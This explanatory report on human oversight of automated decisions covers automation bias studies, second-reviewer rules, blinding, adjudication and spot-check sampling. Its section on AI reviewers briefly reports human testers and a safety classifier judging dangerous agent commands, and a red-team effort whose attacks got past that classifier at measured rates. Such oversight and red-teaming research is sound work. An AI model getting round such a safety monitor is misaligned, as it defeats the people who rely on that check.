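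The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster.

Assistance made students better at telling defective cases from sound ones, not just more likely to reject cases. When checking whether the creditor had asked for more than the original complaint allowed, assisted students caught 17 of 18 defects, while unassisted students caught 11. Assisted students accepted 91% of sound cases, compared with 93% for unassisted students. If they had only become more suspicious, they would probably have rejected many more sound cases. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only 18 defects.

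Worledge and colleagues report that assisted students caught most of the assistant's errors. They still accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unassisted students had judged correctly. The published accuracies imply that the assistant was wrong on about 100 of 1,428 requirement decisions and the assisted students on about 90. If the students caught more than half of the assistant's errors, they must also have rejected a few dozen of its correct recommendations.

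| | People alone | System alone | People who saw the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Carragher and colleagues** | 82% | 95% | 91% |
| **Hua and colleagues** | 65% | 92% | 79% |
| **Worledge and colleagues, average of seven requirements** | 88% | 93% | 94% |

In all three experiments, people did better with the system's output than without it. Only the law students did better than the system itself, and their lead of about one point was not statistically significant. An office that compares assisted reviewers only with unassisted ones could therefore call its oversight a success even when the reviewers add more errors than they remove.

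A likely reason the students did better is that they could check a quoted payment date against the page in seconds. A system that outputs only "same person" gives reviewers nothing to check. The experiment did not test this explanation, because no group saw the recommendations without the quotations. The students were also new to the work and used the assistant for only a few hours, so they had little time to grow complacent. A year-long study at the Los Angeles court is planned.

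### Agreement that comes from a shared screen

Two reviewers who see the same output can agree more often while becoming less accurate. Suppose two reviewers at the benefits office each decide 90% of applications correctly when they cannot see the system's decisions, and their errors are independent, so they agree on 82% of applications. The office then shows them the system's decisions, which are right 80% of the time. Each reviewer accepts the system's decision without checking it on a random 70% of applications and judges the rest as before.

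| | Output hidden | Output shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Each reviewer's accuracy** | 90% | 83% |
| **Agreement between reviewers** | 82% | 87% |

If grants and refusals are equally common, kappa rises from 0.64 to 0.75. Yet both reviewers now leave uncorrected 107 of the 200 errors the system makes in 1,000 files. A manager who saw only the agreement figures would conclude that the system had made reviewing more reliable.

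The advertisement study suggests that this convergence happens in practice, though it involved very few people. Five employees reviewed 120 advertisements with the AI's findings on screen. Two people, one of them from the original five, then reviewed 60 of the same advertisements with the findings hidden.

With the findings shown, the majority of reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. With the findings hidden, the two reviewers marked an average of 26%. One person reviewed under both conditions, marking 57% with the findings and 19% without them. That person marked far fewer scenes than the other reviewer when the findings were hidden, but came close to their colleagues when the findings were shown (59% against 64%). Reviewers who saw the findings agreed fairly well about the product (Fleiss' kappa of 0.61), but Agarwaal and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the same findings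 may have raised their agreement.

Reviewers accepted 75% of the AI's findings about products. On 120 scenes from other advertisements, which people had labelled without seeing the AI's output, 26 of the AI's 56 flags were right, a precision of 0.46. Reviewers could have accepted far too many findings, but precision depends on prevalence, so the gap could also come from a difference between the two sets of advertisements.

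On those 120 scenes, the AI flagged 90% of the defective ones and 33% of the sound ones. If the same rates applied in the main review, where it flagged 70% of scenes, about 65% of the scenes would be defective and about 84% of the flags would be right. Accepting 75% of the findings would then be reasonable, and the reviewers who worked without them would have missed most of the defects. If the AI instead raised more false alarms in the main review, the reviewers may have accepted many of them. The researchers have no reference answers for the main review, so nobody can tell which happened. The hidden reviewer who was new to the advertisements marked only 38% of the scenes that the majority had marked, but may have overlooked real defects.

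The reviews done with the AI's findings hidden were also an imperfect baseline. In those reviews, the person who reviewed both ways spent a median of 4.4 minutes per advertisement on the first 20 and 1.5 minutes on the last 20. The share of scenes they marked fell from 25% to 12%. With the findings shown, that share was 61% at the start and 59% at the end. The AI may have helped a tired reviewer keep finding defects, or it may have supplied marks that the reviewer no longer checked.

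An office should therefore measure reviewers' agreement both with and without the system's output, on cases with known answers if possible. In a similar design, reported in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read mammograms without AI and then, after a six-week gap, with it. A two-year follow-up showed which women had cancer. However, if every reviewer starts without the output, practice or fatigue can be mistaken for an effect of the AI. The office can avoid this by having half of its reviewers start with the output.

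### Green's argument against oversight policies

Laws that rely on human oversight are based on the assumption that people can catch a system's errors. Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and 7 required human input to be "meaningful". He argues that these policies have two flaws.

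First, the policies rely on reviewers to tell an algorithm's wrong outputs from its right ones, which people mostly can't do. Green cites many studies in which they do it badly. Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial-recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. When judges in several US jurisdictions departed from the advice of risk-assessment tools, they often did so to detain people whom the tools recommended releasing. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Giving reviewers the authority to overturn a decision does not solve this problem, because the judges already had that authority.

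The second flaw follows from the first. If a rule permits an algorithm only when a human oversees it, and the human cannot do so effectively, the rule makes a faulty system look acceptable. Green says such policies provide "a false sense of security". They also let agencies and suppliers shift the blame for the algorithm's errors onto the junior staff who are supposed to catch them.

The first claim is too strong if it means people can never oversee algorithms effectively. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and the law students caught most of their assistant's mistakes. A judge who detains more people than a tool recommends may be applying a different standard of acceptable risk rather than failing to recognise the tool's errors.

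But a weaker version of the claim is enough for his argument. The experiments give legislators no reason to assume that an untested reviewer will catch errors, and an office cannot hire only people like the 15 out of 160 who made no mistakes. The second claim is harder to test because we would need to know whether agencies would have rejected a system if the law had not let them add a reviewer. The incentive is real, though, because the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions does not apply if a human meaningfully takes part.

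### Testing the proposed remedies

The default-judgment experiment is the best evidence that the way a system presents its output can make oversight more effective. It used quotations because earlier studies had found that a model's free-form explanations could increase reliance on wrong recommendations, while verifiable evidence could reduce it. But a quotation directs the reviewer to the passages the system found. If the system overlooks a second bank statement, an accurate quotation from the first may make the wrong decision more convincing.

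The form in the advertisement study covered every part of an advertisement, including parts where the AI had found nothing. If the form had skipped the question about the script whenever the AI found no problem there, the question would have been missing from 60 of the 88 reviews in which reviewers marked a problem with the script. A benefits office could likewise require reviewers to check income, household and residence on every file, whatever the system has flagged.

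**Deciding before seeing the output.** If reviewers commit to an answer before seeing the system's, the system can influence only their final judgment, as it did in the experiment by Hua and colleagues. Their published figures imply that when the system contradicted a participant's first answer, the participant switched about half the time if the system was right and about 40% of the time if it was wrong. Participants became more accurate mainly because the system was rarely wrong, and much less because they recognised when to trust it.

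The experiment did not test whether deciding first helps, because it had no comparison group that saw the system's answer immediately. Participants also could not look at the faces again before giving their final answer. A benefits reviewer could reopen the file, which might make her less likely to abandon a correct judgment.

Recording both answers is useful even if it does not prevent automation bias, because the office can see how often reviewers change their minds and, on cases with known answers, whether they change them for the better. The office could also keep the first judgment unchanged and send disagreements with the system to someone else. Hua and colleagues cite research in which statistically combining independent human and algorithmic judgments gave better results than either alone. But each reviewer has to do the full work on every file before seeing the output, so the office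 loses much of the time that assistance could save.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify its use in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval. This answers his objection most directly because it doesn't assume that reviewers can oversee the algorithm well. The default-judgment researchers are following part of this approach by testing their assistant with students before a longer study in the court.

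Waiting for proof also has a drawback, because decisions made without the system contain errors too. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments that the Los Angeles court had already granted and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether. A fair test therefore has to compare assisted reviewers with both the existing process and the system alone.

The test also has to include enough of the system's errors to measure how often reviewers catch them. If a benefits office pilots a system that is wrong in 3% of decisions, 1,000 files will contain only about 30 errors. If reviewers caught 15 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 33% to 67%. The office would need a longer pilot or additional seeded cases to estimate the rate precisely. It would also need to test again whenever a change to the system altered the kinds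 of errors the system makes.

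## Setting up a second review

If tests show that reviewers let through too many of the system's errors, the office can add a second reviewer, who also decides the case before the decision takes effect. Two people can catch errors that one would miss, but they can also overturn more correct decisions, delay the letters and rely on each other. The office has to choose which decisions get a second reviewer, whether that person sees the first reviewer's decision, whether one objection is enough to overturn the system's decision, and who decides when the reviewers disagree.

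### Which decisions get a second reviewer

Second review does the most good where the system is often wrong and its errors cause serious harm. Suppose the system is wrong in 10% of its decisions to stop someone's entire income and in 1% of its small adjustments to housing costs. Suppose also that the office's reviewers each miss 20% of the system's errors, and that a second reviewer would catch 80% of what the first one missed. A thousand second reviews would catch another 16 errors if they covered decisions to stop income, but only one or two if they covered small adjustments, and those errors would matter less to the applicants.

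The office can choose decisions for a second review by type, as in this example, or by risk score. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was a large test of the second method in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. For one group of women, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. For the other women, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

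*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. Interval cancers are cancers found between screening rounds, after a mammogram that led to no diagnosis. The detection rates in the table's first row are from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| | AI score decides | Always two radiologists |
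|---|---|---|
| **Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women** | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| **Interval cancers, per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Share of cancers caught** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Healthy women correctly cleared** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The difference in interval cancers (82 with AI, 93 without) could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, and it did. It could not show how much of the improvement came from using the AI's score to choose the number of readers and how much came from the AI's marks on the images. A benefits office that copied only the scoring might therefore get a worse result.

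A score also misses some cases that need a second review. The version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that screening found in another study, but to only 45% of the interval cancers, which screening had failed to find. More than half of the interval cancers would therefore have gone to a single reader. An office that uses a score should also send a random share of its low-scoring decisions to a second reviewer, to find out what the score misses.

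### Whether the second reviewer sees the first decision

A colleague's answer can anchor a reviewer much as the system's output can. Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues (2015) measured the effect in 87,487 Dutch mammograms in *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading*. The screening programme alternated monthly between hiding the first radiologist's decision from the second and showing it. If either radiologist wanted further tests, the programme recalled the woman.

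| | First decision hidden | First decision visible |
|---|---|---|
| **Women recalled** | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| **False alarms, as a share of all women** | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| **Cancers found, per 1,000 women** | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| **Share of cancers caught** | 83% | 76% |

Hiding the first decision increased the share of cancers caught, but it also led to roughly four additional false alarms for each additional cancer found. In a related series of about 85,000 Dutch mammograms, the two radiologists disagreed about 57% of the recalled women when the first decision was hidden, but only 29% when it was visible. Second readers who could see a colleague's decision seem to have often gone along with it.

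In English breast screening, recalls were less frequent when the first reader's decision was hidden from the second reader. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed data on 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending for the first time, the second reader agreed in 74.7% of cases if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader had seen nothing wrong, the second recalled about 2.3% of women either way. Seeing a recall decision therefore seems to have made second readers more likely to agree, while seeing an all-clear made little difference.

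The two countries' results are compatible because the countries handle splits differently. In the Dutch study, a split led straight to a recall, whereas in England a third reader or a group settled it and could reject the recall. Hiding the first decision produced more splits in both countries. The English recall rate was 3.96% with the decision hidden and 4.16% with it visible, and screening found cancer in almost the same share of women (0.88% and 0.86%). Cooper and colleagues caution that some of the difference may come from the centres. First readers, who never saw an earlier decision, also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded.

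A benefits office can copy the English software, which displayed "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion, but it should leave out the option that let second readers change this setting. The choice of files can also reveal the first reviewer's decision. If the office sends a second reviewer only the decisions her colleague overturned, she knows what the colleague decided before she opens the file, so the office should include some that the colleague upheld.

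Staff might not check independently even when policy calls for it. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. The hospital required two nurses to check 3,563 of these doses, and they nearly always did. But only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

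The required double checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the doses that didn't require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those. Perhaps nurses pay more attention to checks they choose to make, or perhaps careful nurses choose to make more checks. In either case, if a rule requires two signatures on everything, people may mostly sign without checking carefully.

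*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, recommends that the second nurse compare the medicine with the original order before looking at the colleague's check. A second reviewer in the benefits office should similarly start from the application and the payslips, because the first reviewer's summary may contain a misread figure.

### Whether one objection is enough

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of wrong decisions and overturn 5% of right ones, and that they make their errors independently.

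If either reviewer can overturn a decision, the office misses an error only when both miss it, which happens in 0.20 × 0.20, or 4%, of wrong decisions. A right decision stands only if both uphold it, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%.

If both reviewers must object, the office catches 0.80 × 0.80, or 64%, of wrong decisions and misses 36%. The false-alarm rate falls to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

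A third reviewer can also decide the cases where the first two disagree. If this person has the same error rates and errs independently of them, the office misses 10.4% of wrong decisions and overturns 0.7% of right ones. The last two columns of the table show the results of each rule for 1,000 decisions, of which 30 are wrong.

| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Errors missed | Right decisions overturned |
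|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One reviewer** | 20% | 5% | 6 | 49 |
| **Either may overturn** | 4% | 9.75% | 1 | 95 |
| **Both must object** | 36% | 0.25% | 11 | 2 |
| **Third reviewer settles splits** | 10.4% | 0.7% | 3 | 7 |

An office that requires both reviewers to object before it overturns a decision will miss more errors than it did with one reviewer. This is easy to overlook because requiring agreement sounds more careful. The rule makes sense only if overturning a correct decision does a lot of harm.

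Letting either reviewer overturn a decision catches the most errors, but here it also reverses 95 correct decisions. It prevents about two more misses than using a third reviewer, but causes about 88 more false alarms. It is the better rule only if one miss does more harm than about 46 false alarms.

Dutch breast screening shows the same trade-off with real patients. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) studied 99,013 mammograms in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*. The first reader found 616 cancers and raised 2,312 false alarms. The second reader, who could not see the first reader's decision, added 82 cancers and 530 false alarms, which is between six and seven false alarms for each added cancer. Some of the added cancers may also have mattered less, since 59% of the invasive ones were the lowest grade, compared with 40% of the invasive cancers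 the first reader found.

A recall in breast screening leads only to more tests, so the next doctor can correct a false alarm, but an override in the benefits office may be final. The office could soften the rule by letting either reviewer pause a decision, then phoning the applicant or asking for a document before anyone changes the decision.

### When reviewers miss the same errors

Two reviewers will jointly miss only 4% of errors if their misses are independent. If they tend to miss the same ones, the share is

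joint misses = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

where *m* is each reviewer's miss rate and *r* is the correlation between their misses. When *r* is 0, the formula gives *m*², as before. When *r* is 1, both miss exactly the same errors and the joint miss rate is *m*. With a miss rate of 20% and *r* at 0.5, it is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%.

The same formula works for false alarms, with the false-alarm rate in place of *m*. The table uses the same *r* for both kinds of error, though the actual values may differ.

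| | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Either may overturn: misses** | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| **Either may overturn: false alarms** | 9.75% | 7.4% | 5% |
| **Both must object: misses** | 36% | 28% | 20% |
| **Both must object: false alarms** | 0.25% | 2.6% | 5% |

The more the reviewers' errors overlap, the more the pair performs like a single reviewer, whichever rule the office uses. To estimate *r*, the correlation between their misses, the office can give both reviewers the same 100 planted errors. If each misses 20, including 12 that both miss, *r* is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.5.

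An *r* of 0.5 is realistic, judging by the figures in Coolen and colleagues. The first reader missed 250 of 866 cancers, including interval cancers, and the second reader caught 82 of those 250, or 33%. If the second reader was as good as the first, who caught 71% of the cancers, *r* was about 0.54. Some of the cancers that both missed were probably not visible on the mammogram.

The formula assumes that both reviewers miss the same number of errors, but one is often much better at catching them. In Anthropic's permission-prompt study, for example, the testers and the company's automated classifier (auto mode) judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands.

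| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone caught 89.0% of the commands. If either the classifier or the tester could have stopped a command, they would together have caught 943, or 89.6%, so adding a person would have gained 0.6 percentage points. If stopping a command had required both to object, they would have caught only 137, or 13%.

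The testers caught 5% of the commands that the classifier missed (6 of 116), compared with 13.6% of all commands. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people too. But the gain was small mainly because the testers missed so many commands overall. Even if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, and the combined rate would still have been only 90.5%.

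For two reviewers with different miss rates, *m*₁ and *m*₂, the formula becomes

joint misses = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + *r* × √[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

which gives an *r* of about 0.09 for the testers and the classifier. That looks close to independence, but with miss rates as different as 86% and 11%, *r* cannot be higher than about 0.14. An office with one strong and one weak reviewer should therefore look at the share of the strong one's misses that the weak one catches, which is easier to interpret.

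Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Someone who examines one important change a day might do much better than the testers, but the study did not test that.

### The AI Act's two-person rule

EU law will require a second reviewer for remote biometric identification, for example when software compares faces from a camera with a database. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

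According to *Recital 73* of the Act's explanatory preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the requirement exists because a wrong match can have significant consequences for the person. The two reviewers may work for different organisations, and one of them may be the system's operator. The preamble adds that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that it may be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically.

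Both people must confirm the match, so either reviewer may overturn the system by objecting. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 matches, of which 100 are wrong, and the reviewers have the same error rates as before.

| | Wrong matches that get through | Right matches lost |
|---|---|---|
| **One reviewer** | 20 | 45 |
| **Two reviewers, independent errors** | 4 | 88 |
| **Two reviewers, *r* = 0.5** | 12 | 66 |

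The rule protects people whom the software mistakes for somebody else, but it also loses some correct matches. That is a sensible priority when a match could get someone turned away or detained, but less obviously right when the software is used to search a station for a missing child. The rule also doesn't help when the software fails to recognise someone, because there is no identification to confirm.

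The word "separately" suggests independent checks, but Article 14 does not expressly forbid showing the first person's answer to the second. An organisation that wants the benefit of two opinions should hide the first answer from the second person, even if the law does not require it.

The article also has no rule for what happens when reviewers disagree. Read literally, "at least two" might allow an organisation to ask a third person after one has refused, and act on two confirmations out of three. If reviewers' errors are independent, 10.4% of wrong matches would get through this way, compared with 4% if one refusal were final. The share would rise further if the organisation kept asking until it had two confirmations. The organisation should fix the number of reviewers before anyone looks at the match.

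The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. People can lose their freedom or their right to stay in a country because of a wrong match in these areas. The exception could therefore remove the second reviewer from some of the cases where an error would do the most harm, although the rest of Article 14 still applies.

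### Who settles a split

Unless one reviewer's objection is enough to decide a case, someone has to adjudicate when reviewers disagree. British breast-screening services use either a third reader or a small group, according to *Arbitration guidance*, which rests on expert opinion. In the trial that Cooper and colleagues analysed, 13 of the 46 centres used a third reader and 33 a group. The European Commission's screening guidelines also mention letting the two original readers reach a consensus.

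Adjudication adds little work. In the benefits office's example, the two reviewers disagree on about 102 of 1,000 decisions. But only about 10 of those are wrong, so the adjudicator will mostly see mistaken objections and may get used to dismissing them.

The Dutch data show how many cancers this could miss. In the related series, a third radiologist later reviewed the cases on which the two readers had disagreed and decided which women the programme should have recalled. When the second reader could not see the first reader's decision, following the third radiologist's decisions would have cut the recall rate from 3.4% to 2.2%. But the share of cancers caught would have fallen from 83% to 76%, cancelling the whole gain from hiding the first decision. Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues (2004), in *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands*, similarly warn that a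 panel may fail to identify every abnormality that later proves malignant.

Adjudicating only the doubtful objections may avoid this loss. Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues, in *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, examined disagreements in which the radiologist who wanted a recall had only a low suspicion of cancer. Sending just these to a third reader would have lowered the recall rate without reducing the share of cancers caught. The benefits office could do the same by asking reviewers how sure they are. If a reviewer is certain the system is wrong and can point to the payslip that proves it, the decision changes at once. If she only has doubts, the file goes to the adjudicator.

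The adjudicator should decide the case before reading the reviewers' reasons, and should not know who wrote them, since the adjudicator may give more weight to a senior colleague's name than to the argument. The office also needs a deadline for the adjudicator's decision and a rule for what happens until then. If a refusal would leave someone without any income, the office could keep paying them until the adjudicator decides.

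### Asking the same reviewer twice

A small office may have only one person who knows the rules well enough to review a case. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026) tested whether a second opinion from the same person is useful. In one experiment, 113 people judged the same 80 pairs of faces three times in a single session. In another, 83 people judged the pairs once a week for three weeks. They rated each pair on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", and the researchers averaged the ratings.

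| Accuracy | Single session | A week between decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **One decision** | 81.8% | 80.0% |
| **Two by the same person** | 82.8% | 81.8% |
| **Three by the same person** | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| **Two by different people** | 84.9% | 84.3% |
| **Three by different people** | 88.5% | 88.5% |

Two different people did slightly better than one person who decided three times. One person's repeated ratings of the same pairs were also more closely correlated (about 0.7 in the single session) than two people's ratings (0.54), so averaging one person's ratings could correct less error. Waiting a week made no clear difference.

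People's third answers were no more accurate than their first, so the gain came from combining the answers, not from practice. In the single session, people changed their minds at least once about 21% of the matching pairs and 36% of the others, but in those cases they more often gave two right answers out of three than one. When a reviewer looks at a file again, the office should therefore keep both answers and combine them, rather than replace the first with the second. If the two differ, it can instead send the file to someone else.

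The six-point scale could also help with ordinary second reviews. If one reviewer is certain that the system is wrong and the other only guesses that it is right, the average rating favours the first, whereas plain yes and no answers would leave a tie. The office could use the ratings to settle some disagreements without a third reviewer, provided it has tested whether its reviewers' confidence is a reliable guide to their accuracy.

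### Shared responsibility, cost and delay

People may check less carefully if they know a colleague will also check. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, published in March 2026, tested 82 nurses from two children's hospitals in simulations. The researchers planted errors in the medication, and the nurses checked it alone or in pairs whose members were supposed to work independently.

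| Planted errors caught | One nurse | Two nurses |
|---|---|---|
| **All nurses** | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| **At least five years' experience** | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| **Less than five years' experience** | 73.0% | 67.0% |

If two nurses each caught 66.3% of errors independently, together they would catch about 89%. The pairs did much worse, no doubt partly because some errors were hard for everyone. But the less experienced nurses also caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two. The second check helped experienced nurses but brought the others no significant benefit.

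This loss of effort can cancel out the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose the benefits office's reviewers each miss 20% of errors when they work alone, but 30% when they know someone else will check the file. If *r* is 0.5, two reviewers together miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%. The office then pays for two reviewers and misses almost as many errors as it did with one. It can reduce the temptation to put in less effort by not telling the first reviewer which files will get a second review, and by using seeded cases to measure each reviewer's own misses.

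How much a second reviewer helps also depends on what they have to look for. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, found that two nurses caught more planted errors than one but still missed many. According to ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, pairs caught a wrong vial every time, while single nurses caught it 54% of the time, but pairs caught a wrong dose only 33% of the time and single nurses 9%. In another simulation that ECRI describes, a second nurse with a checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors, or 80% when the checklist included a prompt to verify the patient's identity. Rewriting the review form may therefore catch more errors than adding a reviewer.

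Evidence from real wards is thinner. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found only 13 studies, of uneven quality, and only three were randomised. The results among doctors are more encouraging. 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* summarises a randomised trial in which emergency doctors regularly cross-checked each other's patients. This significantly reduced adverse events, though mainly near misses.

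Catching one more error can take many hours if errors are rare. In the children's hospital, each double check took 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with single checks and 2.12 with double checks. If both results applied to the same ward, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of double-checking. That time may be justified for a drug that can kill, but it is hard to justify for a vitamin tablet.

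In Dutch breast screening, radiologists accounted for less than 10% of the €66 cost of an examination. Reviewing takes up a far larger share of a benefits office's budget, so a second reviewer adds proportionally more to its costs. At ten minutes a file, a second review of 1,000 decisions takes 167 hours, and adjudicating the 102 on which the reviewers disagree takes another 17.

A second review delays every applicant, including those whose first decision was right. If files wait three days for a second reviewer and 3% of decisions are wrong, 97 of every 100 applicants wait without benefiting. The office could pay grants immediately and send only refusals to a second reviewer. This would protect people from losing money they need, but wrong grants would still get only one check, and someone might later have to repay the money.

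### An AI as second reviewer

As a second reviewer, an AI system costs less per file than a person and adds almost no delay. In Anthropic's study, the classifier blocked 800 (88%) of the 910 dangerous commands that the testers had approved. The testers would have been much less effective as second reviewers of the classifier's decisions.

This advantage depends on the AI making different errors from the system it checks. If the office's system decides applications with a language model and a second copy of the same model reviews them, both copies will probably misread the same payslips. If the reviewing AI and the human reviewer each miss 20% of errors, and the human has come to rely on the same model's summaries, *r* might be 0.9. Together they would miss 18.4% of errors, only slightly fewer than the human alone.

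An AI reviewer's errors are also easier to exploit, because it may make the same ones every time. Apollo Research wrote attacks designed to get past Anthropic's classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. An applicant who finds a forged document that the software accepts can reuse it and tell others.

The office can limit the damage from the AI's false alarms by not letting it overturn decisions itself. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to the radiologists' consensus meeting even if neither had flagged it, but the AI could not recall a woman itself.

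An AI cannot replace either person under Article 14(5), which requires "natural persons". No such rule applies to a benefits office's own decisions, but an AI reviewer would not give a solely automated decision meaningful human involvement. The office would have to use the AI in addition to the human reviewer, and it should seed cases for both and count the errors each catches that the other missed.

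## Spot checks

Even with a second reviewer, some wrong decisions will reach applicants, and the office does not know how many. It can estimate the number with a spot check, in which someone re-examines a sample of finished decisions. If a team leader picks a few files that catch her eye, she may well find errors, but nobody can calculate an error rate from those files.

### From a tolerance to a result

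The office first writes down which error it wants to limit, how much of it is tolerable (for example, "fewer than 1% of refusals are wrong"), and how certain it needs to be. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), a study of how UK and EU public bodies are supposed to check AI outputs, mentions a British testing framework with an illustrative pass mark that requires reviewers to find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. A team that accepted 17 of 20 outputs would pass with 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95%, so the true share could easily be below the pass mark.

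Next, the office lists every decision from the period, including refusals and decisions that no reviewer saw. A decision missing from the list cannot be sampled, so the result does not cover it. Such gaps can affect the result considerably. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, calculated error rates for US food assistance from public records that leave out households found to be ineligible. These rates were generally a few percentage points lower than the official ones.

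A computer then draws the sample at random from the list. Staff should not replace a file they can't find with one they can, because the missing files may be the ones somebody handled badly. If 6 of 300 files are missing and the other 294 decisions are right, the error rate in the sample is between 0% and 2%.

The checker decides each case without seeing what the system or the first reviewer decided. The office must decide beforehand what information she may use. If she works only from the original file, she measures how well the office handled the information it had. If she also calls employers and banks, she measures whether applicants received the right amount, and she will find errors that no reviewer could have spotted, such as a job the applicant never declared.

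Finally, the office estimates the error rate and acts on it. If 6 of 300 sampled decisions are wrong, probably about 200 of all 10,000 are wrong, so correcting only those six would leave most of the errors in place. The office should look for a common cause, such as one employer's payslips, and search the whole list for it. Once it has fixed the fault, it needs a new sample, because the old one was taken before the fix.

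### How many cases to check

Suppose the checker finds no errors at all. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a sample can miss the wrong decisions by luck. If a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, each random case is right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* cases are all right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

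(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, a spot check of 300 cases that finds no errors gives an upper bound of 3/300, so the office can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Every error in the sample raises the bound.

| Errors found | Upper bound with 300 cases | Cases needed to support "below 1%" |
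|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.0% | 300 |
| **1** | 1.6% | 474 |
| **2** | 2.1% | 630 |
| **3** | 2.6% | 775 |

If a spot check requires a sample with no errors, even a good system may fail it. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half of what the office tolerates, only 22% of samples of 300 cases will contain no errors, so the system will usually fail. With a sample of 2,000 cases, the office could allow up to 12 errors and still support the claim that the error rate is below 1%. The same system would then pass about 79% of the time.

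The bound depends on the number of cases checked and hardly at all on their share of all decisions, so a fixed percentage, like the 10% in the EDPS's checklist, is a poor rule. An office with 500 decisions would check 50, and if all 50 were right, it could conclude only that the error rate is below about 6%. An office with 100,000 decisions would check 10,000. If 2% of those were wrong, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.7% to 2.3%. Checking 1,000 would take a tenth of the work and give an interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%, which may be all the office needs.

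The share of decisions sampled does matter when it is large. To show that fewer than 1% of its 500 decisions are wrong, the small office needs 225 clean cases instead of 300, because fewer unchecked decisions remain that could be wrong. That is still almost half of its files, so it could instead draw one sample from a whole year's decisions, if neither the system nor the rules changed in that time.

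### Checking risky decisions more often

An office may want to look more closely at decisions that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose it divides 10,000 decisions into a low-risk group and a high-risk group and draws 300 at random from each. Statisticians call this a stratified sample.

| | Decisions | Checked | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors |
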